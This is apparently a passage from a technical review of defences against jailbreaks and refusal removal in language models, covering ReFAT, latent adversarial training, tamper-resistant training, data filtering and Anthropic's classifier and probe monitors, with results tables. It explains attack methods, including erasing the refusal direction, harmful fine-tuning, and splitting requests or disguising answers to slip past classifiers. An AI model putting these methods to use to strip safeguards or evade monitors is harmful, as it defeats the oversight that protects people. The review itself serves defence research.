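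This matches the earlier results fairly well. Circuit breakers held up when an attacker applied the same alteration to every request, as in the original test that suppressed refusal, but failed when a program or a person adapted the input to each request. They still resist unadapted attacks and add some work for an adaptive attacker, though they also cause more refusals on sensitive but harmless subjects. tbenthompson, whose team broke the model, still called the method "a major step forward in adversarial defense" and thought it generalised better than most.

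### Use in released models

Gray Swan is the only developer known to have reported using circuit breakers in a model it released. It built the model, Cygnet, from Llama-3 8B, offered it through its own service, and reported that it scored higher than the original Llama model on both conversation and general ability. Larger developers may use something similar without disclosing it.

Zou and colleagues suggested another use for circuit breakers that does not require the rerouting to be unbreakable. When a circuit breaker trips, the activations change enough for a probe to detect, so a provider could stop the answer and show the user a clear message instead of nonsense. The large providers have since deployed probes as monitors, but have not reported using rerouting.

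## Adversarial training against a suppressed refusal signal

Unlike circuit breakers, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) depends on the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) suppressed this direction in a model during training and taught the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. They wanted it to judge harm from other evidence, so that it would still refuse when a jailbreak weakened the usual signal. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

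### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

Yu and colleagues first checked whether jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal. They tested Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with 400 harmful requests and four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, a second language model that rewrites the request, a genetic search over prompts, and a fixed set of handwritten templates. They then measured how the successful jailbreaks had shifted the model's activations. For every attack and model, the average shift was close to the opposite of the refusal direction, far more so than chance would explain.

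Yu and colleagues then ran the successful jailbreaks again, but reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value for undisguised harmful requests. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks. This is limited evidence of how the jailbreaks worked, because adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might cause a refusal however the jailbreak worked. However, the intervention barely changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge and conversation, so it did not make them refuse everything.

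A second group, Coalson and Hong (2026), found the same pattern in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. All six attacks they tested weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Neither study rules out other effects of jailbreaks. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, Yeo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks also weakened the features they had associated with harm.

### The training objective

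Training uses harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Let H(x) be the model's activations on a request x, R the refusal direction at each layer, and f(y | x, H) the log-probability of the answer y given those activations. The loss on harmful requests is

L₁ = −p · E[f(y | x, H(x) − R)] − (1 − p) · E[f(y | x, H(x))]

where E is the average over the training examples and p is the chance of suppressing the signal at a given training step. The loss on harmless requests is

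L₂ = −E[f(y | x, H(x))]

and training minimises L₁ + L₂. Yu and colleagues tried four values of p and chose 0.5, so the model practised refusing with and without the signal equally often.

In the earlier example with two numbers per token, the flagged prompt is at (4, 2) and the direction is (4, 1). Subtracting the direction moves the prompt to (0, 1), and its score falls from 18 to 1, below the threshold of 13.5. One of the harmless prompts in that example is also at (0, 1), so a model with only two numbers per token could no longer tell the two prompts apart. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and training rewards the model for using the rest of them to detect harm.

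The direction shifts as the weights change. Yu and colleagues therefore recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

ReFAT needs much less computation than adversarial training on text, which has to search for new jailbreaks as the model changes. ReFAT skips the search by assuming in advance what a successful jailbreak would do to the activations. Where ordinary refusal training uses one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (working out how to adjust its weights), one well-known text method needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes. ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, or about 1,000 times fewer passes in total. Yu and colleagues report a figure of 1,700, which matches the reduction in forward passes alone.

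To check the assumption, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and found that versions of the refusal direction from the last few layers were among the most damaging to refusal. They concluded that suppressing the refusal direction approximates the worst case. However, 99 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are unlikely to include a highly damaging one, so searching for the worst direction would have been a harder test.

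### Results on three models

The first six rows of the table give attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automatic judges.

| Measure | Llama-3 8B | With ReFAT | Mistral 7B | With ReFAT | Gemma 7B | With ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10.4 | 7.6 | 41.1 | 5.8 | 28.7 | 5.2 |
| Optimised suffix | 27.1 | 13.3 | 63.5 | 16.6 | 61.4 | 11.6 |
| Rewriting by another model | 29.9 | 11.5 | 69.7 | 21.8 | 38.4 | 8.8 |
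| Genetic search | 2.1 | 0.9 | 77.4 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1 | 5.5 | 72.9 | 6.5 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3 | 10.4 | 85.6 | 21.1 | 92.8 | 18.8 |
| Harmless questions answered, % | 97.2 | 97.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| General knowledge, % | 65.9 | 65.2 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 7.24 | 6.98 | 7.02 | 6.94 | 6.60 | 6.53 |

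The gains came partly from suppressing the refusal signal during training, not just from extra examples of refusal. When Yu and colleagues trained the same models on the same data without suppressing the signal, suffix attacks still succeeded 28.3% of the time on Llama-3, 57.5% on Mistral and 54.7% on Gemma.

ReFAT's side effects look small. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous, only Mistral refused noticeably more often after the training. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the training data included 150 other XSTest questions. No ReFAT model refused more than six of 5,700 ordinary knowledge questions.

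### Searching for the perturbation instead

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also trains a model to refuse while something disturbs its activations, but nobody tells it which direction matters. Casper and colleagues used an early form that pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pushed it towards a specific harmful one. For each request x, with refusal y and harmful answer ỹ, an automated adversary looks for the change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely:

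minimise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the size of δ capped

Here f is the part of the model before the disturbance δ, g is the part after it, and L is the loss for a given answer y. The trainer then adjusts the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. The search repeats for every batch, so training takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary refusal training, by Sheshadri and colleagues' count.

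They combined LAT with a similar perturbation of the embeddings on Llama-3 8B. The success rates of five attacks fell from 9–49% to 0–7%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand, though they describe this as relatively difficult.

Yu and colleagues tested the released LAT version of Llama-3 alongside their own ReFAT model. On average, the four prompt attacks in the table succeeded 16.6% of the time against the undefended model, 9.0% against LAT and 7.8% against ReFAT. LAT was better against suffixes and genetic search, and ReFAT was clearly better against rewriting. The difference was much larger when the attacker removed the refusal direction, which worked 45.0% of the time on the LAT model and 10.4% on the ReFAT model. The two models were trained on different data, so small differences between them mean little.

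On this evidence, knowing the refusal direction reduced the compute needed for training and gave much better protection against removal of that direction, but little or no advantage against ordinary jailbreaks. LAT also works when there is no refusal direction to target. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to remove hidden triggers that make a model misbehave and to make a model forget specified knowledge, neither of which ReFAT addresses.

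### Tests by other groups

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results. They tested DeepRefusal, a successor built on the same idea, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DeepRefusal suppresses one fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and trains the model to recover after the opening of a harmful answer.

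Coalson and Hong tested the defences on five models with six attacks, three of which they optimised against each defended model. The average attack success rate was 3.3% against DeepRefusal and 2.1% against LAT, whose perturbations do not target a named direction. The two methods refused harmless requests about equally often. Against Coalson and Hong's own method, which suppresses several directions, the rate was 1.6%, but the difference from LAT was not statistically significant. Their method answered more harmless requests, 88.5% compared with 77.6% for LAT.

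They also gave the attacker white-box access and removed a refusal direction from each defended model. They found this direction either with the usual difference of means or with an optimisation that searches for the vector with the strongest effect on refusal. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over four Llama and Gemma models.

| Training | Difference of means removed, % | Optimised direction removed, % |
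|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| LAT | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepRefusal (one direction) | 6.5 | 17.1 |
| Coalson and Hong (several directions) | 0.4 | 4.6 |

DeepRefusal outperforms LAT only when the attacker removes the kind of direction DeepRefusal trained against. The two perform about equally against the optimised direction. These results are averages, and they vary widely between models. Removing the difference-of-means direction never worked on the LAT version of Gemma-2 9B but worked 56.5% of the time on the 2B version.

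Other groups have reported different figures for the same defence. On Llama-3, Xie and colleagues found that removing the direction succeeded 91.0% of the time against LAT, hardly lower than the 92.5% for the undefended model. Yu and colleagues measured 45.0%, and Coalson and Hong 51.5%. The groups used different test requests, which probably explains at least some of the difference, along with how they judged answers.

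Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked at why LAT might be vulnerable to removal of the refusal direction. They trained Llama-2 7B with the older form of LAT and found that two components explained about 74% of the variation between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% for the original model. The training had concentrated refusal, contrary to their expectation. After they removed each model's refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safest reading is that LAT didn't help.

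The main outside test of ReFAT itself is unfavourable. It comes from *INSEP*, a J.P. Morgan study that proposes a rival defence. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied ReFAT and LAT separately to eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked each model by editing its weights in four ways and by supplying the opening of a harmful answer. On an overall score combining harmlessness, answer quality and retained knowledge, ReFAT did worse than the undefended model in five of the eight cases, and LAT in two.

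Editing the difference-of-means direction out of Qwen2.5 7B gave a harm score of 0.80 (out of 1) without a defense and 0.73 with ReFAT. When attackers supplied the start of the answer, ReFAT raised the harm score from 0.10 to 0.53, while LAT reduced it to almost zero.

Brugere and colleagues had an incentive for competing methods to do badly. They used each method's published default settings, although their own search over settings raised the overall scores of most methods they tuned by up to 0.32. They also didn't test jailbreaks that disguise a request, which Yu and colleagues had mainly designed ReFAT to resist. But ReFAT was also meant to withstand removal of the refusal direction, and it mostly failed to on Qwen.

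This may be because ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction during training. When Xie and colleagues altered DeepRefusal to do the same, attacks that removed the direction succeeded on Llama-3 75.8% of the time, up from 0.2%. They had found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, and training against a direction that doesn't control refusal would teach the model little.

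Measures of over-refusal also vary widely. LAT's Llama-3 answered 98.0% of Yu and colleagues' XSTest questions but only 60% of the 50 that Coalson and Hong used. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that the LAT model refused 44.6% of requests in OR-Bench. In the same study, an adaptive attack on LAT succeeded 12.9% of the time, more often than any of the fixed attacks tested.

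Neither method was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. Nobody seems to have published an attack designed to defeat ReFAT, and no developer is known to have reported using either method in a product.

### Dependence on the remaining signals

ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when one signal is suppressed, but the model may come to depend on another signal that an attacker can also suppress. Yu and colleagues report failures that suggest this, in which some suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3 by getting it to switch to Italian or an unusual colloquial English. ReFAT had computed the refusal direction mostly from standard English instructions, and Yu and colleagues recommend using more varied ones.

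Coalson and Hong's method finds a refusal direction, trains the model to refuse without it, finds the direction the model now uses, and repeats this ten times while suppressing all the earlier directions. A control version suppressed only the latest direction in each round, so the model could go back to earlier ones. After training, they removed all ten directions from Llama-3. Harmful compliance was then 97% in the control version and 1% in the full one. The control model had learned several directions that could cause refusal, but it had no other working way to refuse once all of them were removed.

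A model that learns to use other evidence also refuses more harmless requests. When Xie and colleagues raised the probability of suppressing the signal during training from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, refusals of harmless requests rose from 20.0% to 28.5% and then 49.5%. Without its best evidence of harm, the model must rely on weaker evidence, which also appears in a larger share of harmless requests.

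Suppressing several directions doesn't remove the limit either. An attack that scrambles the order of words in a request succeeded 21.5% of the time against Coalson and Hong's version of Gemma-2 9B, but never against the LAT version. In the Llama-3 model they examined most closely, only the first five of the ten directions were active on harmful requests, and they suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse by means that no single direction captures. They tested no models trained to reason at length before answering, and they warn that such models may refuse through different mechanisms.

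## Making refusal harder to remove from open weights

Users can run a downloaded model without its filters, so developers of open-weight models have to build any protection into the weights before release. That protection has to survive both refusal removal and harmful fine-tuning. Most of the defences below try to make refusal harder to remove, and one takes dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that refusal matters less.

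### Why concentrated refusal is easy to find and easy to remove

Which parts of a network produce refusal depends partly on how the developer trained it. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models in three ways and measured how much individual components contributed to refusal in each version. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain supervised fine-tuning, whereas preference optimisation spread the effect over many components.

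Each version also had its own weaknesses. Plain fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma most exposed to prompts that use role-play or press the model to be agreeable. The Qwen models mostly resisted those prompts, but all three versions were vulnerable to requests written in a simple cipher. No training method spread refusal out while also preserving general ability and allowing refusal to be corrected with small edits.

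The last of those conditions conflicts with the first. If refusal depends on one signal, researchers and attackers can both easily find and change it. Spreading refusal out makes this harder for both, and for a developer who wants to correct an overcautious model with a small edit.

Concentration does not explain every weakness. Plain fine-tuning spread refusal fairly evenly across Gemma's components, but that version was still vulnerable to role-play. Nguyen and colleagues tested disguised prompts, not refusal removal, so the evidence for a link between concentration and removal comes mainly from research on refusal directions.

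### Spreading refusal over the answer

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is concentrated because refusals are short and nearly identical. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined, and then gave an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these "extended refusals" and 5,711 ordinary question-and-answer pairs.

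They then removed a refusal direction from the original and the retrained models. For each model, they chose the direction whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Refused before removal, % | Refused after removal, % | Knowledge before, % | Knowledge after, % |
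|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The effect is large, but the refusal figures may slightly overstate it. An automatic judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it could have counted nonsense as a refusal, and 10.9% of the edited Llama model's answers were incoherent. Even if all of those counted as refusals, the model would have properly refused about four questions in five. Brugere and colleagues found a more extreme case. One defence they tested lowered the harm score of Gemma-2 2B to 0.007, but only 17% of that model's answers addressed the question.

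It is less clear that the longer format caused the improvement. The experiment had no control model trained on the same harmful prompts with ordinary short refusals, so some of the gain could have come from extra refusal training. Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the improvement by the retrained models keeping harmful and harmless prompts further apart after the edit. That is true of the two Qwen models but not of Llama, where the distance after the edit was 83.3 in the original model and 61.0 in the retrained one, even though the original refused far less.

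Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test whether extended refusal survives harmful fine-tuning, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. There is little reason to expect that it does, since ten thousand training examples were enough to teach the longer refusals and an attacker can train in the opposite direction.

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, tries to spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It scores how well that direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

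d = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores)

In the earlier example with two numbers per token, the harmful prompts score 17, 23 and 26, and the harmless ones score 6, 8 and 1. The means are 22 and 5 and the variances are 14 and about 8.7, so d is 289/22.7, or about 12.7. Training lowers d at the layers where it is highest, and also penalises the model for departing from its original refusals and answers to harmless prompts. If d is close to zero, the difference of means barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the model must be using something else to refuse.

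Editing the difference of means out of Qwen2.5 7B gave a harm score of 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without a defence. An automated search for the best edit raised these scores to 0.17 and 0.85. INSEP also had the best average overall score on all eight models in the study.

INSEP's designers ran these tests themselves, under conditions that favoured the defence. The attacks mostly estimated the direction from prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, and no attacker searched for a new direction on the defended model. Brugere and colleagues also set harmful fine-tuning aside as a separate threat, although an attacker could use it instead.

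### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training targets harmful fine-tuning directly, and it uses no theory of how refusal works. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first add an ordinary safeguard to the model. They then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of it, measure how much of the safeguard is left in the copy, and adjust the original so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise

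λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after the simulated fine-tuning, E is the average over several kinds of attack, and L_TR is a loss that is low when the safeguard has survived. L_retain keeps the model useful by penalising errors on ordinary text and changes in its activations from their starting values. λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the two losses.

Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps. Calculating exactly how every original weight affects the attacked copy would take a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed change added to the weights. They can then apply the correction computed for the copy to the original.

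The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, mattered a great deal. An earlier method aimed to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. A loss that pushes the attacked copy towards maximum uncertainty about the next word worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

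TAR was tested for two purposes, with very different results. The first was to suppress knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons in Llama-3 8B. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with other safeguards were back above 60%. The TAR model's general knowledge score also fell, by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects.

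TAR's second purpose was to protect refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. TAR also lowered conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The gain in protection is small and the model is clearly worse, so the claim that TAR "greatly improves tamper-resistance" depends on the knowledge experiments. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, the cheap method Lermen and colleagues used.

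### Longer and more varied attacks

TAR has done worse in tests by other researchers. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence, and overturned conclusions from the original evaluations by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR together with a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities, and concluded that such safeguards are susceptible to simple attacks.

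Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama-3 8B. Among these were TAR, ReFAT, LAT and circuit breakers, whose developers had released the weights. The researchers searched over 40 settings for each attack on each model, and none of the defended versions withstood every attack. They also cite a review that found defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other groups support only several hundred.

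Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker changes only the length of training. They surveyed 15 defences and sorted them by aim. Some try to stop harmful training from working. Others let it work but try to make the model's general ability collapse at the same time, leaving the attacker with a harmful but useless model. The researchers then implemented six of the defences, covering both aims, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did not test TAR.

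Each defended model was fine-tuned on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The fine-tuning lasted 3,375 steps, more than 50 times as long as the attacks TAR simulates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

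The results varied more than "all 72 runs" suggests, because the count includes a run in which harm rose by only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harm score of a model called Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. VAA may also have made the model less capable, since the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on a set of general tests at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. In other runs the attacker recovered harmful behaviour but the model lost capability, which is partly what the second group of defences is designed to achieve. Each run used a single random seed.

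The result is still a problem for anyone relying on these defences, because the developer must commit to a defence before the attacker decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and colleagues on testing image classifiers, that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Extra steps cost attackers more, but at the prices Volkov reported for fine-tuning, many could afford to spend many times as much.

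### Filtering the training data

All of these methods try to defend a model that has already learned the dangerous material, or to suppress that material afterwards. Developers can instead filter the material out of the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training. Removing refusal would then reveal little, and an attacker would have to teach the model the missing subject. Dombrowski and colleagues describe refusal as lowering a model's willingness to answer and filtering as lowering its ability.

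*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training language models on data after filtering out text about dual-use biology, meaning biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. For comparison, most of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks on TAR lasted 500 steps.

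This was a demanding test because the attackers fine-tuned the model on biorisk papers that experts had labelled, aiming to teach it the field as well as stop it refusing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from a research group involved in the work, reports that the filter also discarded a significant amount of harmless text. According to the summary, the models still kept most of their performance, and a better filter should lose less.

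This is the strongest resistance to fine-tuning among the methods covered here, although the evidence comes from the developers' own tests. Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it cannot protect a model that already exists. It works much better for subjects that depend on specialised knowledge, such as virology, than for fraud or harassment, which need little more than fluent writing. A filtered model might still use dangerous information that a user supplies or that it finds with a web browser.

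Evidence from biological models is less encouraging. These models learn from data such as protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and a developer can filter out sequences from dangerous organisms. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this filtering was an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

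*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports more pessimistic results. It measured what these models could predict about viruses and found that fine-tuning could, in some cases, quickly restore knowledge that filtering had excluded. Some of that knowledge may already have been in the models, because simple linear probes could extract potentially dangerous information from their activations without fine-tuning.

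The difference from *Deep Ignorance* may come from the kind of knowledge involved. Proteins from an excluded virus can closely resemble proteins that remain in the training data, so a model may need little new information to relearn them. Instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure probably have fewer close equivalents in ordinary text.

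## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it can put safeguards around the models. It has described two versions of one such safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. The 2025 version used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. The version described in January 2026 begins with a probe on Claude's activations.

### Separate classifier models

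In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make such a weapon would need correct, detailed answers at many stages and could not tell wrong answers from right ones. If a project has ten stages and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The 60% comes from their most successful red teamer. They call their own version of this calculation illustrative because it assumes that the stages are independent and equally hard.

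The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content Claude may and may not produce. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training writes questions and answers that cover the categories on the list. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new threat, they change the rules and generate new examples.

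One classifier checks the user's input. The other checks Claude's output, estimating after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so that the system can stop an answer partway through. Its training loss compares the estimate at each token with the label for the whole answer, so if an answer starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later, training penalises the classifier for calling the opening harmless.

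The prototype was robust but refused too much traffic to be usable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate. They tried to get it to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

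An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to generate answers.

Anthropic then let the public attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post on the demo, nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each, while 339 people got past the first question.

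Participants in the demo had an automatic grader that told them whether their answers were good enough, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But the classifiers Anthropic put into production in May 2025 were smaller than the ones in the demo and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust.

### Monitors that reuse the model's computation

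Much of the 23.7% overhead comes from running a second model on text that Claude has already processed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to avoid this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about making biological weapons. They then tested the monitors on disguised prompts and on prompts that red teamers had written during the earlier work.

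One monitor reused all but the last layer of the guarded model and retrained that last layer. It needed about 4% as much computing as the guarded model and performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25%. A linear probe needed about 0.1% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2%. The 4% and 0.1% figures are illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose the architecture of its models.

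The probe's success depended on how it combined scores across tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a few harmful words barely change the average of a long text. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt have a harm score of 1 and the rest score 0. The overall average is 0.01, but a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token reaches 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999, by the end of the harmful passage. The better probe used the highest value of this running average.

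Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a classifier cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens every prompt and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs much more. With the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, compute use fell more than tenfold and accuracy hardly changed. They warned that a cascade could also create a new weakness, because a prompt that fools the first stage never reaches the second, but they had not tested this. The red teamers' prompts came from attacks on other classifiers by people who did not know about the probes, and the researchers said probes might do relatively worse under direct attack.

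Outside Anthropic, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar design for a different task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as those about medical treatment. These conversations include innocent requests, so the probes do not detect misuse. The probes were about as accurate as text classifiers built from medium-sized language models and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

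The probes were still too inaccurate to use alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. A system that refused requests on that basis would wrongly refuse many users and miss about half of the high-stakes conversations. A first stage can have a much higher false positive rate, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. When McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores, the combination did better than either alone across a range of computing budgets. This was true even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

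### From two texts to one exchange

While Anthropic was looking for monitors that used less compute, red teamers were finding weaknesses in the original design. Anthropic's post on the 2026 system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes two types of attack that still worked against that design. Some attackers broke a harmful request into harmless-looking parts for Claude to reassemble. Others got Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

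These attacks often made Claude's answers worse. Some lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Others had a smaller effect, and Anthropic took this variation as a sign that attackers would probably find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks Claude's answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more computation than the pair. Anthropic then reduced the computation with a two-stage cascade, in which a small exchange classifier screened everything and a larger one checked what it flagged.

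The production system described by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026 replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

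These scores are logits, which can be any number. The logistic function σ from the earlier probe example turns a logit into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher logits mean that harm is more likely.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −4. The combined logit is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, a probability of about 0.46. If the classifier's logit were −2, the combined logit would be 0.75 and the probability 0.68. The probe therefore both chooses what the classifier checks and has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision, so a mildly reassuring score from the classifier cannot cancel a strong warning from the probe.

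Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At those rates, more than 99% of escalated queries would still get an answer.

### The probe's mathematics

At token t, the probe joins the activations from every layer of the model into one long list, ψₜ. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

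zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

This is the same calculation as in the example with two numbers per token, but with far more numbers. In the researchers' tests, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4% when it used every layer and higher when it used fewer.

A single token can have a high score for no good reason, and in a system that stops an answer as soon as the score is too high, one such token would block a harmless answer. During training the probe therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

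z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one stray token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 tokens have logits of −4. The stray token alone would give a probability of harm above 0.999, but the average logit is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 0.88. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average like the one in the 2025 study, so that it has to store only one number between tokens.

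The loss function deals with the awkward consequence of labelling every token by the outcome of the whole exchange. Take two exchanges that begin with the same harmless sentences, one of which later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss pulls the probe towards "harmful" on that opening in one case and "harmless" in the other, so it settles near a probability of 0.5 for text that contains no harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

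L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

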